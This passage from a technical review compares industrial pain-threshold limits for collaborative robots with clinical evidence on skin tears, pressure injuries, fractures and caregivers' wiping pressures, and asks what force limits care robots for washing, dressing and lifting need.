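The sample of eleven people was small, and both teams had to estimate the pressure at the plunger's corners, which the sensor film did not cover. But Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, also found pressures mostly below the ISO limits, in 90 healthy men aged 20 to 50. Their third quartile was 91 N/cm² at the abdomen, where the limit is 140, and 78 N/cm² at the nerve in the crook of the elbow, where the limit is 180. At the back of the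 hand it was 234 N/cm², above the limit of 190. Subjects were told to stop when their pain reached 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, about half the worst pain of shutting a toe in a door, so pain presumably began at lower pressures than those recorded.

The two-limit rule does not capture one effect of contact size. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed three aluminium plungers into the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 N with the 7 mm plunger, 64 N with the 14 mm plunger and 32 N with the 24 mm plunger. Under the rule, a larger area should never lower the permitted force. The researchers cannot yet explain the result. Material may also matter, since the foam pad in the earlier studies usually allowed more force than the 14 mm plunger. The ISO pressure limits are based on the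 14 mm plunger, so if it is the least painful of the three for a given force, those limits are a poor guide to other tools.

An anaesthetic cream on the skin raised the average pain threshold for the largest plunger at the same spot from 32 to 77 N. Much of the early pain from a broad, hard contact therefore seems to arise in the skin. Someone with reduced feeling in the skin could notice this first warning later, or not at all.

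Shape also matters in impacts. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a wedge and a cylinder at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. The sharper shape typically caused pain at a lower force, and the researchers doubt that a single force limit for each body part can cover robots of different shapes. Behrens and colleagues found that with the foam pad, people tolerated 1.8 times as much force in an impact as in a clamp, and with the plunger, 2.8 times as much pressure. Doubling the force limit for impacts is therefore slightly too generous on average, and at some sites the ratio was as low as 1.1.

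### How many people a given force would hurt

The most useful product of these studies for care is probably the statistical model, because it lets a designer choose a different percentile. Behrens and colleagues fitted this curve to the thresholds at each site:

share of people in pain at force f = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln f − β₀ − β₁x)/α))

x is the proportion of men in the group, from 0 to 1, and β₀, β₁ and α depend on the site and the kind of contact. For the foam pad clamped on the forearm muscle, β₀ is 4.14, β₁ is 0.25 and α is 0.26. With 70% men and a share of 75%, the formula gives about 100 N, which is the proposed limit in the table above. The researchers chose 70% men to represent a factory. Most care home residents are women, so x should be much lower there.

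The next table applies the formula to force levels from the earlier trials. It assumes that all the force acts through a pad 3 cm across, which concentrates it more than a washcloth would and less than a cuff caught on a thumb.

| Force on the forearm | Where the level comes from | Healthy women in pain | Healthy men in pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 N | Safety stop for washing with a cloth | 1% | 0.5% |
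| 35 N | Pause for help in the hybrid dressing system | 10% | 4% |
| 120 N | Safety threshold in *Dressing in Motion* | 92% | 82% |
| 160 N | ISO/TS 15066 | 97% | 93% |

The small percentages are rough because they come from the tail of a curve based on only 13 women and 28 men. The large ones are more reliable. A robot that clamped a forearm through this pad at the ISO force limit would hurt almost everybody.

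The simulated care benchmark by He and colleagues limits force on the arm and abdomen to 35% of 100 N and 60 N respectively, the same values that Behrens and colleagues propose. But a 100 N load on the arm causes pain in three quarters of a mostly male group. Under the model, 35% of that load would still hurt about one healthy woman in ten, and the arm limit would have to be about 29 N to keep that share at one in twenty.

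### The standards for factories and for personal care

In 2025, ISO added the requirements for collaborative robots to ISO 10218-2, its main standard for industrial robot systems. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* states that the aim is to include verified limits in that standard, and that the results of the follow-up projects went to the standards committees. Anyone who uses "the ISO limit" for a care robot should therefore name the edition and the table. For a clamped forearm muscle, the 2016 specification and the Fraunhofer proposal differ by 60 N.

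The limits are meant for accidental contact. ISO/TS 15066 treats any unintended contact between robot and worker as a hazard, and such contact must not go beyond the onset of pain or cause even a slight injury. The DGUV information sheet tells designers to minimise contact, to restrict unavoidable clamping to the arms and hands, and to give a trapped person a way to get free. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx, but a feeding robot works a few centimetres from both, several dozen times a meal. The sheet does not cover household, service or medical robots.

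ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the standard for robots outside the factory. It covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, devices that physically assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It does not cover robots that count as medical devices, so a machine that repositions hospital patients may fall outside it. The standard requires manufacturers to identify hazards, reduce the risks and verify the result, but it has no table of pain limits like the one for industry. According to the standard, no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed when ISO published it, and the Mainz project did not finish until later that year.

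ISO has since added two guidance reports, ISO/TR 23482-2 (2019) on applying the standard and ISO/TR 23482-1 (2020) on safety tests. It has also drafted a new edition of the standard that widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in general. Manufacturers can use these tests to measure force, but someone still has to decide how much force a person with thin skin and a stiff shoulder should have to accept.

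### What a limit on accidents leaves out

The table has no lower limits, so a robot that never touches the care recipient complies with all of it. The upper limits are also far above the forces needed for washing. A penalty on force above 160 N would stay at zero even if the robot pressed 25 times as hard as its average in the washcloth trials.

Pressure limits have the same problem. The 135 kPa under a limp elbow propped on a thin edge is less than a tenth of the ISO limit for any site on the arm.

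However, the same table is too strict for lifting a whole person. If one robot arm carries half of a 60 kg person's weight under the thighs and the other carries half under the back, each supports about 300 N, while the force limits are 220 N for the thighs and 210 N for the back. A chair holding the same person would also exceed the limits. The limits are based on a robot pushing into someone over a fairly small area, and they make no exception for the force needed to hold a person up.

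The Mainz measurements also covered only brief contact. The force rose at 2 to 5 N per second, so a subject with a threshold of 58 N felt the plunger for 12 to 29 seconds before it withdrew. Nobody held a load just below the threshold for ten minutes, let alone overnight. The limits for clamping nevertheless apply to any duration, on the assumption that a trapped worker can soon get free. Someone lying on a robot's forearms, or with an arm in a sleeve, often can't get free.

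A related gap is that the studies did not test repeated contact. Behrens and colleagues left at least 45 seconds between clamping tests so that earlier presses would not affect later ones, and Park and colleagues left ten minutes between sites. These pauses make the measurements cleaner, but washing someone involves many strokes over the same skin within a few minutes. The force in these tests was also applied straight down. Behrens and colleagues' clamping device measured force along only one axis, and they note that it could not show whether shear, which wiping and dressing both cause, contributes to pain.

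The method requires participants to feel the onset of pain and press a button at that moment. Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, stroke, heart disease, or diseases of the nerves, muscles or joints. These exclusions are sensible in an experiment that deliberately causes pain, but they rule out a large share of the people who need help with washing or dressing. Those people's tissue strength and sensitivity to pain may both differ from the volunteers'.

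### The case for borrowing the limits anyway

Despite all this, the industrial data are often better than the alternatives. Several of the dressing systems use safety stops with no stated basis in pain or injury, so other researchers cannot check whether the limits are justified. The pain studies are public, cover most of the body and include data from several hundred people. Other researchers have checked them thoroughly enough to find a probable error in the pressures.

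The measurements are also a reasonable fit for accidental contact in care, such as when an elbow swings into the person's shoulder while the robot reaches for a towel. As in a factory, this contact is brief and the ideal force is zero. The measurements can serve as an upper bound here because a force that hurts most healthy adults is very unlikely to be acceptable in care, whatever the care recipient's condition. But a force that healthy adults tolerate may still injure someone frail.

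A designer can turn such a bound into a speed. Behrens and colleagues use a simple model in which the peak force of an impact is

F ≈ v·√(m·c)

Here v is the robot's speed, m its effective mass and c the stiffness of the body part. DGUV's test equipment represents the forearm with a spring of 40 N per millimetre. Behrens and colleagues propose an impact limit of 170 N for the forearm muscle. The robot reaches this limit at 21 cm per second when its effective mass is 16.5 kg, and at 33 cm per second when its effective mass is 6.5 kg.

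For care, the 5th percentile for healthy women is a more sensible starting point. In their model, it is about 65 N for a blunt impact on the same muscle, which lowers the permitted speeds to 8 and 13 cm per second. These speeds are slow, but a designer can recover some of the lost time by using a lighter arm or padding, or by slowing down only near the person. The size of any further reduction for frailty would have to be based on clinical evidence, because it cannot be determined from measurements on healthy volunteers.

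An industrial limit set higher than a task's own limits on needed contact can serve as a last check on accidents, if it is lower than the force at which most healthy people report pain. The 2016 force limits for the forearm, abdomen and face are too high to meet even this condition.

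## Clinical evidence on frail and impaired bodies

A pain limit protects a person only if contact starts to hurt before it injures, and only if the person can feel the pain and report it. The volunteers in the industrial pain studies met both conditions fairly well, but many care recipients do not. Evidence about care recipients comes mainly from clinical records, reviews and guidelines, which describe injuries in detail but almost never report the force that caused them.

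### Skin tears

A skin tear is a wound in which dragging, rubbing or a blunt knock peels skin away from the tissue below, often leaving a loose flap. In young skin, the thin outer layer (the epidermis) interlocks with the thicker layer beneath it (the dermis) along a wavy boundary. Van Tiggelen and Beeckman (2022) explain in *Skin tears anno 2022* that this boundary flattens with age, while the skin loses collagen and elastin, the fibres that keep it strong and springy. The epidermis then comes away more easily. Blood vessels also become fragile, and blood that leaks under the epidermis helps lift it when something rubs the skin. Studies of older people in France and Finland found advanced skin fragility of this kind in 27% to 37.5% of participants, mainly on the arms. Long-term steroids and blood thinners raise the risk.

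Garcia-Martinez, Leyva-Mendivil and colleagues (2019) reproduced the effect in a computer model in *Biomechanical aspects of skin aging*. Flattening the boundary raised the stress on it when a load dragged the skin sideways. The model used idealised skin, so it supports the explanation but doesn't give the force at which a real forearm would tear.

Older skin does not seem to produce more friction against cloth than younger skin. In *Skin-textile friction and skin elasticity in young and aged persons* (2009), 32 young and 28 older people rubbed their forearms on various textiles. The average friction coefficient, the ratio of sideways force to pressing force, ranged from 0.30 to 0.43 depending on the fabric, with no significant difference between the age groups. A sleeve that presses on the arm with 10 N therefore drags it with about 3 to 4 N at either age. But the older skin was less elastic,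 which the researchers link to larger displacements of the tissue. A robot's wrist sensor could therefore give the same reading for both arms even if the older one was much closer to tearing.

The industrial pain tests pressed straight down, so their results don't cover this kind of load. Pain may also come too late to prevent injury. A tear hurts because the dermis contains nerve endings, but the skin has already parted by the time the person feels it.

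Estimates of how many residents have a skin tear at a given time vary widely. *Best Practice Recommendations for the Prevention and Management of Skin Tears* (Nokaneng, Heerschap and colleagues, 2025) lists 3.0% in Belgian long-term care, 20.8% in Canadian and 41.2% in Australian. The Australian figure is very uncertain because it comes from 14 of 34 people in two dementia facilities. Studies also define and count tears differently. *The epidemiology of skin tears in the institutionalized elderly* (Malone, Rozario and colleagues, 1991) reports 0.92 tears per resident per year in one large facility, based on incident reports, but a follow-up check suggested that staff reported only about one tear in three.

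### Which care activities cause tears

The 2025 definition of a skin tear, unlike the earlier one, lists patient handling as a cause. Nokaneng and colleagues also warn that people who need help with washing, dressing and moving are at higher risk because of the forces involved. The number of tears each activity causes is much harder to determine.

In *Prevalence of Skin Tears in Elderly Patients*, Hawk and Shannon reviewed two months of incident reports from six care facilities in Pennsylvania. Among the 119 residents with tears, falls accounted for 31.9% and moving about in a wheelchair for 15.1%. The forearm was the most common site, and about four in five tears occurred on the day and evening shifts, when most care takes place. However, most facilities have to report falls, which probably inflates the share attributed to them. Malone and colleagues found no known cause for almost half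 of the tears they studied. Among tears with a known cause, wheelchairs and bumps into objects each accounted for a quarter, and transfers and falls for less.

Clinicians give handling a larger role in skin tears. In a 2010 survey that Van Tiggelen and Beeckman describe, the most common causes included equipment injuries, transfers, help with daily activities and the removal of wound dressings. The list has no separate figure for helping people put on or take off clothes. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory found 240 reports of skin tears that mentioned transfers, but the total number of transfers is unknown, so the risk per transfer can't be calculated.

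Studies of risk factors are only slightly more helpful. *The prevalence and associated factors of skin tears in Belgian nursing homes* found that residents who depended on others for transfers were more likely to have a tear. *Risk factors for skin tears in the older adults* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pooled two studies of dependence in daily activities and found an odds ratio of 1.75. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 5.22, so the data fit anything from a lower risk to a much higher one. Purpura, the purple patches left by bleeding under the skin, was more clearly associated with tears (odds ratio 3.31). A caregiver can see these patches before the robot starts, and a camera might detect them.

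The handling advice is easier to apply to a robot. Nokaneng and colleagues tell caregivers to avoid gripping skin with their fingertips, keep their nails short, take off jewellery and pad equipment. A robot gripper with two narrow fingers comes close to the fingertip grip they warn against. They also recommend long sleeves for protection, so accepting some friction while putting on a sleeve may prevent a worse injury later in the day. In one Australian study, applying moisturiser twice a day cut the rate of skin tears by nearly half. Spreading it is needed contact, but none of the bathing robots described earlier was scored on it. The same guidance recommends less frequent bathing, which a reward for clean skin alone would not encourage.

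### Pressure injuries

Pressure injuries, or pressure sores, develop when a load deforms the skin and the tissue beneath it for too long, usually over a bone. The main international guideline comes from three expert bodies covering the United States, Europe and the Pan Pacific region. Its chapter on causes, NPIAP/EPUAP/PPPIA's *Pressure Ulcers/Injuries* (2025), describes four ways in which the load can do damage:

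- It squeezes blood vessels, so cells run short of oxygen and waste builds up. In animals, changes in the cells may take more than 90 minutes to appear.
- When the load comes off, returning blood releases the accumulated waste and can cause inflammation.
- It squeezes the lymph vessels, which normally drain fluid and waste, and these close under less deformation than blood vessels do.
- It distorts the cells themselves. At high deformation this can kill them within minutes, though researchers have seen it mainly in muscle and fat.

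Muscle tolerates loss of blood flow much less well than skin, so damage can begin in the muscle while the surface looks healthy. A sensor on a robot's arm measures pressure at the surface. The deformation near the bone also depends on the bone's shape and how much soft tissue covers it, so two people with the same surface pressure can have very different risks.

In general, the higher the pressure, the less time tissue can bear it. Researchers first drew this relation as a curve in 1959 and 1976, and later work changed it to an S shape, in which the tolerable pressure is fairly high for short periods, drops steeply as time increases, and levels off at a low value. A cost that multiplies pressure by time has a different shape, so it will be wrong at one end of the curve or the other. Repeated squeezing and release may also add to the injury, so a brief pause does not necessarily reset the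 total.

The guideline concludes that "exact damage thresholds cannot be predicted" because tolerance varies so much between people and within the same person, so it gives no pressure at which damage starts. It recommends keeping both the size and the duration of loads on vulnerable tissue low.

Its companion chapter, NPIAP/EPUAP/PPPIA's *Repositioning for Pressure Injury Prevention* (2025), suggests turning most people at risk every two or three hours if they have a suitable mattress. In two trials, 1.3% of those turned every two hours developed an injury, compared with 0.3% of those turned every three hours. The difference could easily be chance, and the panels rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. They do not doubt that people at risk need to be turned.

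The advice for turning a person is to lift them instead of dragging them, check for objects underneath, and loosen the sheets afterwards so that they stop pulling on the skin. Caregivers should also remove handling equipment from under the person unless it is designed to stay there. A robot that left its arms under someone while waiting for its next instruction would break this rule, even if it had lifted them gently.

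### An industrial limit beside a tissue figure

The 2016 industrial limit for clamping the forearm muscle, 180 N/cm², equals 1,800 kPa.

No equally precise limit exists for tissue that is under load for hours. The nearest familiar figure is the pressure at which the smallest blood vessels close, about 32 mmHg (4.3 kPa) according to the tutoring site Varsity Tutors. The industrial limit is about 420 times as high.

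Much of this gap comes from contact area. A separate limit caps the total force at 160 N, so a robot at the industrial limit may press this hard only through a very small contact. Over a 40 cm² pad, 160 N gives an average pressure of 40 kPa, about nine times the blood-vessel figure.

| Pressure | Where it comes from | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 kPa | 2016 industrial limit for the forearm muscle | Brief clamp |
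| 500 kPa | Limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for the same site | Brief clamp |
| 40 kPa | 160 N industrial force limit over 40 cm² | Brief clamp |
| 5 kPa | Washcloth at its 20 N stop, over 40 cm² | Seconds per stroke |
| 4.3 kPa | Approximate closing pressure of small blood vessels | Matters when sustained |

Whether pressure above 4.3 kPa does harm also depends largely on how long it lasts. The washcloth exceeds 4.3 kPa too, but a wipe that lasts a few seconds does not deprive tissue of oxygen. Even under sustained load, 4.3 kPa is not a damage threshold, because according to the guideline some vessels probably stay open at very high deformation. Limiting every contact to 4.3 kPa would rule out ordinary washing, as well as lifting a 60 kg person on 800 cm² of padding, where the pressure averages 7.5 kPa.

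The two figures also serve different purposes. The industrial one is meant to limit pain when a robot accidentally traps a worker, while the blood-vessel figure marks a pressure at which blood flow may begin to fail. The Mainz pressures behind the industrial limit look too high, but even the 500 kPa that Behrens and colleagues propose instead is more than 100 times the blood-vessel figure.

### Fractures during handling

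Weak bone can break without a fall, such as when someone twists an arm into a sleeve or turns a person while one leg stays in place. People with osteoporosis and people with spinal cord injuries, who lose bone in their paralysed limbs, are at risk. Contractures, which are shortened muscles or other tissues that keep a joint from moving fully, add to the danger because the joint can't move with the applied force.

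A force limit at the gripper is a poor guard against this because the arm works as a lever. Suppose the elbow bends at a right angle and the robot pulls the wrist sideways with 15 N, 25 cm from the elbow. The pull twists the upper arm with a torque of

15 N × 0.25 m = 3.75 N·m

The same pull 5 cm from the elbow produces only 0.75 N·m, although the force sensor reads 15 N in both cases. If the shoulder is flexible, the arm rotates and the torque drops, but if it is stiff, the bone and joint have to resist the full torque.

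Clinical studies document how common fragile bones are much better than how often care breaks them. According to *Fracture risk in long term care*, long-term care residents are two to four times as likely to have a fracture as people of the same age living in the community, and studies have documented spinal fractures in 30% of residents. These figures include fractures from falls, so we can't tell from them how many bones broke during transfers or dressing. *Exploring nursing perspectives on moving and handling in older people with osteoporosis* (Coulter Smith, Pearson and colleagues, 2017) notes that the implications of osteoporosis for hospital nursing were less well documented than advances in its diagnosis and treatment. The project produced training for staff but no count of injuries.

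Medical records may also miss people at risk. *Osteoporosis management in Australian aged care facilities* cites an estimate that over 80% of residents have osteoporosis, while in the NCHS survey of American assisted living, 19.1% did. Part of the difference is probably real, since assisted living residents tend to be healthier. But the Australian study mentions that residents can be difficult to test for the disease. A robot that moved joints cautiously only for people with a recorded diagnosis would probably treat many fragile arms as strong.

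### When pain gives no warning

People normally shift their weight when pressure becomes uncomfortable, often without noticing. *Pressure Injuries and Management after Spinal Cord Injury* explains that without sensation and mobility, pressure no longer prompts a change of position, and the skin breaks down. It also states that raising the head of the bed above 30 degrees makes shear injury in deep tissue more likely. This conflicts with feeding, because someone who eats in bed has to sit up. A feeding robot could keep every contact at the lips below 1 N while the person's back slowly slides down the mattress.

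Sensation can also fade more gradually. The review *Skin tears* notes that older people with reduced feeling, including those with nerve damage from diabetes, may not notice an injury when it happens or afterward. If a robot asks such a person whether its contact hurts, they could truthfully say no even though it has just torn their skin.

Other people feel pain but cannot report it in time. Ousey, Heerschap and colleagues (2026), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Understanding Dementia and Skin Tears*, explain that dementia weakens a person's ability to process information and can delay their responses. By the time the person complains, a snagged sleeve may be pulling much harder. People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may be fully aware of the pain but unable to find the word for it. Some also mix up "yes" and "no", so a spoken confirmation is unreliable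 too.

Dementia can change the forces of contact as well as what a person reports. Some types cause rigid muscles, tremor or sudden movements. Ousey and colleagues say that people with fragile skin who become agitated or resist care are at higher risk of skin tears, although in Malone and colleagues' facility, residents with tears were no more likely than others to have impaired mental status. A person who pulls away from a robot may be in pain, frightened or unwilling. If the robot keeps hold of their sleeve, it is in effect restraining them, and caregivers may use physical restraint only as a last resort to prevent serious injury. For people with dementia, it seems better for the controller to treat resistance as a reason to let go than as a disturbance to overcome.

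### Whether pain thresholds change with age

The evidence doesn't show that older people reliably feel pain at lower pressures, so it doesn't support a simple rule for scaling the industrial limits down by age.

Some studies find that the pain threshold rises with age. *Age-Related Changes in Pain Perception Are Associated With Altered Functional Connectivity* compared younger and older groups, 70 people in all. The older group tolerated more pressure on the finger, wrist and shoulder before it hurt, but then rated the pain as more intense, perhaps partly because the pressure was higher by the time they reported it. If this pattern holds in care, an older person might complain later than a young one and already be in more pain.

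Other studies find that pressure pain thresholds change little with age, or fall. In *Reference Values of Joint‐Specific Pressure Pain Thresholds in Healthy Male Individuals*, men over 50 had a threshold about 18% higher at the elbow than men under 30, but age made no significant difference at the ankle, knee, breastbone or forehead. *Building a Biopsychosocial Conceptual Framework to Explore Pressure Ulcer Pain*, a review, cites research in which older people had lower thresholds. The robot studies can't resolve this disagreement. Park and colleagues found higher thresholds in their older group at every site, but that group's average age was 38.5.

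Sex and existing pain look like better guides. *Pain thresholds in elderly individuals* tested 230 people aged 60 to 96. Women first felt pain at an average of 44 N and men at 63 N. Nearly half the sample had chronic pain, and their average threshold was 45 N, compared with 55 N for those without it.

Soreness can also be local. In *Altered Pain Sensitivity in Elderly Women with Chronic Neck Pain*, women of about 70 with neck pain had an average pain threshold of 287 kPa at the neck, compared with 376 kPa for women without it. The two groups hardly differed at the shin muscle. Lowering a robot's pressure limits by the same amount across a frail person's whole body would therefore be too strict in some places and too lenient in others. Asking people where they already hurt before the robot starts would probably be more useful than asking their age.

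However, none of these thresholds marks the start of injury. Knowing exactly when an 85-year-old first feels pain would not show how far a sleeve can drag their forearm skin before the skin tears.

### Blisters and repeated rubbing

A few laboratory studies have looked directly at how friction from robots damages skin. They concern wearable robots, such as devices strapped to the leg to help with walking. A cuff that shifts slightly with each step can rub the same spot thousands of times a day.

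In *A Verification Method for Testing Abrasion*, Yamada, Xuewei and colleagues (2017) looked for safe combinations of shear stress (the sideways force per unit of skin area) and time. The higher the shear stress, the fewer rubs it took to raise a blister. They also built a test rig with a robot arm to check their safety data. *Safety verification method for preventing friction blisters* (2017) deals with the same hazard in assistant robots.

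The number of rubs that skin can take at a given shear stress before it blisters is the closest the evidence comes to a usable shear limit. If that number is N, each rub uses up 1/N of the allowance. For illustration, if N were 1,000 for light strokes and 100 for firm ones, a wash with 50 light strokes and 5 firm ones on one patch of skin would use 5% + 5% = 10% of the allowance. The sum assumes that the order of the strokes doesn't matter and that skin doesn't recover between washes.

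Blisters typically come from repeated rubbing, but fragile skin can tear in a single pull. A robot could therefore stay well within a limit set to prevent blisters and still tear the skin of a forearm on its first stroke.

### Adding these injuries to a cost

The clinical evidence makes a good case for adding shear and duration to a cost based on force and pressure. Shear is best expressed as an estimate of how far the skin moves, since the same sideways force displaces older skin further. Duration has to include the time a person spends lying or sitting in one position between tasks, even if the robot is not touching them, because the tissue under a hip is loaded all day.

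Joint angle is the third. With θ for the current angle, θ_max for the furthest this person's joint moves comfortably, and m for a safety margin, a designer could use

penalty = γ·max(0, θ − (θ_max − m))

If a shoulder lifts comfortably to 70 degrees, a 10-degree margin starts the penalty at 60 degrees. For someone with fragile bones, a hard constraint at 70 degrees would be better than a penalty alone, because getting a sleeve on is never worth a fracture. The robot should also limit torque, since a joint can stiffen before it reaches its usual limit.

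The last addition, individual risk, is harder to express as a number. The odds ratio of 3.31 for purpura compares how often skin tears occur, and part of the difference could come from other illnesses or medicines. It does not mean that the person's skin tolerates 3.31 times less force. Until someone measures how such factors relate to the force skin tolerates, it is safer to use them to change the method of care. The robot could use a softer tool or a looser garment, or leave the task to a caregiver.

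Clinical records can't supply the missing thresholds because hardly any injuries are recorded with a measured force. Staff usually find a tear after the event, and a pressure injury may result from a whole night's load. Robots could help by logging force during every wash, with caregivers inspecting the skin afterwards, but this would take many sessions. If a resident had 0.92 tears a year, all from one wash and one dressing a day, there would be one tear in about 800 sessions. If staff reported only a third of tears, the true rate would be one in about 260. A study as large as the 240-trial dressing experiment would therefore expect at most about one tear, even if the participants were frail residents and the robot was no safer than ordinary care.

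## Measurements of caregivers and surveys of care recipients

Accident limits and injury records can help a designer decide when a robot should stop pressing, but they don't give the force it should aim for. To find that force, the designer could measure how hard skilled caregivers press, since they wash and move people every day, mostly without hurting them. The designer could also ask care recipients where and how they want a robot to touch them. The two methods sometimes give different results, and measurements of older patients' skin suggest that either can be wrong.

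### How hard nurses wipe

The most useful figures come from bed baths in Japan. For *Minimum wiping pressure and number of wipes that can remove dirt*, Konya, Nishiya and colleagues (2023) had 101 nurses from two hospitals, with an average of 18.7 years of experience, wipe a healthy adult's forearm while a sensor recorded the pressure. The nurses wiped as they would for an ordinary patient, for one with vulnerable skin and for one with heavily soiled skin.

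Nursing studies report pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and 10 mmHg is about 1.3 kPa. The nurses applied about 5 to 40 mmHg for an ordinary patient. As a group they pressed more lightly for vulnerable skin, but about 5% pressed much harder or wiped much more often than the rest. Many of these outliers were in the vulnerable-skin condition, so some nurses apparently consider a hard wipe gentle. Ten nurses reported skin problems during bed baths, mostly redness or peeling, and four of them were outliers.

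To find out how much pressure cleaning needs, the researchers put lipstick, as a stand-in for skin oil, and an iodine solution on the forearms of 50 adults. They wiped the skin with disposable towels and measured the remaining colour in photographs. The table shows the fewest wipes that removed at least 80% of the dirt, the level they counted as clean.

| Wiping pressure | Wipes for lipstick | Wipes for iodine |
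|---|---|---|
| 5–10 mmHg (0.7–1.3 kPa) | 3 | 2 |
| 10–20 mmHg (1.3–2.7 kPa) | 2 | 2 |
| 20–30 mmHg (2.7–4.0 kPa) | 1 | 1 |
| 30–40 mmHg (4.0–5.3 kPa) | 1 | 1 |

Konya and colleagues recommend at least three wipes at 10–20 mmHg, which leaves some margin. Only 14 of the 101 nurses wiped three times at 20 mmHg or less with a disposable towel. Another 12 wiped three times but with more pressure, and 75 wiped at least four times. A robot that learned by imitating these nurses would also learn their surplus wipes.

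However, Suga, Ishii and Nakanishi (2023), in *Effect of Wiping Pressure on Body Hygiene of Bed Bath*, found no correlation between wiping pressure and how much washing cleaned the skin. They taped a thin sensor to the skin because the mat an earlier study had put under the limb may not show the pressure on the skin itself. They also swabbed the skin for traces of organic matter before and after each of 40 washes, which cut the reading by 73% on average. If the finding is right, a washing robot hardly needs a lower limit on pressure beyond touching the skin. But one experimenter did all the washes, as consistently as possible, on one young woman's shins, so the pressure may have varied too little to reveal an effect.

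### What the pressure does to older skin

The upper end of the range has better evidence. In *Effects of consecutive bed bathing with weak versus ordinary pressure*, Konya, Yoshida and Watanabe (2024) tested 127 hospital patients with an average age of 82.7. A nurse wiped each forearm three times, one at 10–20 mmHg and the other at 20–30 mmHg, the pressure nurses routinely use, and repeated this the next day. The researchers measured water loss through the skin, which rises when the skin's outer barrier is damaged, and the water content of the outer layer.

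The weaker pressure caused no significant change in either measure. The ordinary pressure made both worse, and the skin had not recovered by the next day's wash. Water loss rose most in patients with dry skin, who made up about 60% of the group. No patient had a wound or other adverse event, so the trial shows early damage to the skin barrier rather than injury.

The patients probably could not have warned the nurse about harm to their skin. In an earlier trial that Konya and colleagues cite, older patients were about equally satisfied with both pressures, although the stronger one impaired their skin. High comfort ratings in trials of bathing robots therefore do not show that the skin was unharmed. A reward learned from people's choices between washes would also fail to penalize harm that they did not notice.

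The weaker pressure also seems safe on the legs, where skin is often drier. Shishido and Yano (2026), in *Effects of bed baths with weak wiping pressure*, found no lasting barrier damage the day after a single wash in 27 older patients with heart disease, but they did not compare it with a stronger pressure. They come from the same university as Konya, so another group ought to repeat these results before anyone includes them in a standard.

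Unlike the industrial tables, these studies together give a washing robot a target pressure range with evidence for both limits. If a washcloth touches 40 cm² of skin, 10–20 mmHg corresponds to about 5 to 11 N. The washcloth robot that Erickson and colleagues tested averaged under 6 N, which is consistent with that range, but its 20 N safety stop corresponds to 37.5 mmHg over the same area, well into the range that impairs older skin. However, the evidence for the two limits comes from different people. The cleaning test used the forearms of people with an average age of 24.6, and wrinkled skin may need more pressure or more wipes.

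It is also unclear whether one firm wipe is worse than three light ones. Three wipes at 7.5 mmHg total 22.5 mmHg, close to the 25 mmHg of one firm wipe, so a cost function that sums pressure over time would score them almost the same. The hospital trial did not test this because both forearms received three wipes.

### Recordings of therapists and clinicians

*OpenRoboCare* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 21 occupational therapists, 19 of them final-year students, carrying out 15 care tasks, including bathing, dressing, placing a bedpan and moving someone between bed and wheelchair. The therapists worked on two manikins, weighing 68 kg and 17 kg, each covered with 44 fabric pressure sensors.

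Contact forces during bathing were typically around 0.1 to 2 N, while turning or repositioning the body could take more than 20 to 30 N. The therapists often used their whole arms, for instance to brace the body during a roll. They generally pressed harder on the limbs than on the torso because they used the limbs as levers.

The bathing forces are surprisingly low. A force of 2 N over 40 cm² is a pressure of less than 4 mmHg, lower than any in the lipstick test. For 2 N to match the nurses' 20–30 mmHg, the sponge would have to touch less than 8 cm² of skin, about the area of a few fingertips. More likely, the therapists pressed lightly because the researchers had told them to pat the skin gently and because the manikin did not need to be cleaned.

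Recordings on real people were also faint. Lakshmipathy and colleagues found that when the clinicians wearing pressure gloves washed volunteers mildly, many readings were hard to distinguish from noise and some were below the gloves' minimum of 0.04 N. Even if all 65 pads on a glove were pressed just below that minimum, the total force would be only about 2.6 N. The researchers gave the clinicians no definition of "mild" or "strong", so the recordings reflect how three clinicians interpreted those words.

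Neither set of recordings is detailed enough to define a complete cost function. The manikin sensors covered about 320 cm² each on average, so the same reading could come from a flat palm or a knuckle. The gloves had much smaller pads but did not measure shear. When Lakshmipathy and colleagues made a robot hand match the clinician's total pressure, the hand still spread that pressure differently over the body.

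### Where people would accept a robot's touch

*PrioriTouch* surveyed 98 people, who looked at a sketch of a soft, inflated, human-like home robot and marked where they would be comfortable with its touch during practical help, emergencies and expressions of sympathy. Their average age was 58, and 49 of them reported a disability, so they resemble care recipients more closely than the volunteers in most robot trials do.

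They chose the arms and hands most often, and favoured the back for firmer support. Few chose the buttocks or genitals. The survey asked about places and not about force, so the researchers converted the answers into a force limit for each body part b:

limit(b) = 0.7 × pain limit(b) × S(b)

S(b) is the number of times people chose body part b, divided by the number for the most popular part. The pain limits come from Behrens and colleagues' tests on healthy adults. For illustration, suppose the pain limits are the ones they propose, 100 N for the forearm and 60 N for the abdomen. If the forearm is the most popular part and people chose the abdomen half as often, the resulting limits are 70 N for the forearm and 21 N for the abdomen.

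The formula gives a robot a starting point for a new person, but it treats the popularity of touch at a body part as if it were tolerance for force there. Someone who does not want a robot to touch their groin is unlikely to mind less because it presses with only 2 N. But a person who cannot wash themselves needs help there too. With a pain limit of 100 N and S = 0.02, the force limit is 1.4 N, which over 40 cm² is again below every pressure in the lipstick test, so the robot would touch a place the person wants left alone and might still not clean it.

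The 70 N limit is too high for the arm. Spread over 40 cm², 70 N is about 130 mmHg, more than six times the top of the pressure range that left older patients' skin unharmed. Behrens and colleagues' model predicts that 70 N applied through the 3 cm pad used in their clamping tests would hurt about 60% of healthy women.

### From preferences to priorities

A robot that leans across someone to wash the far arm may touch the abdomen, chest and shoulder at once, and reducing the force at one contact can increase it at another. PrioriTouch ranks the controller's objectives instead of adding up weighted penalties. A robot arm can usually move its elbow while its hand stays almost still, so the controller can handle the first objective, then work on the second using only movements that do not disturb the first, and so on down the list.

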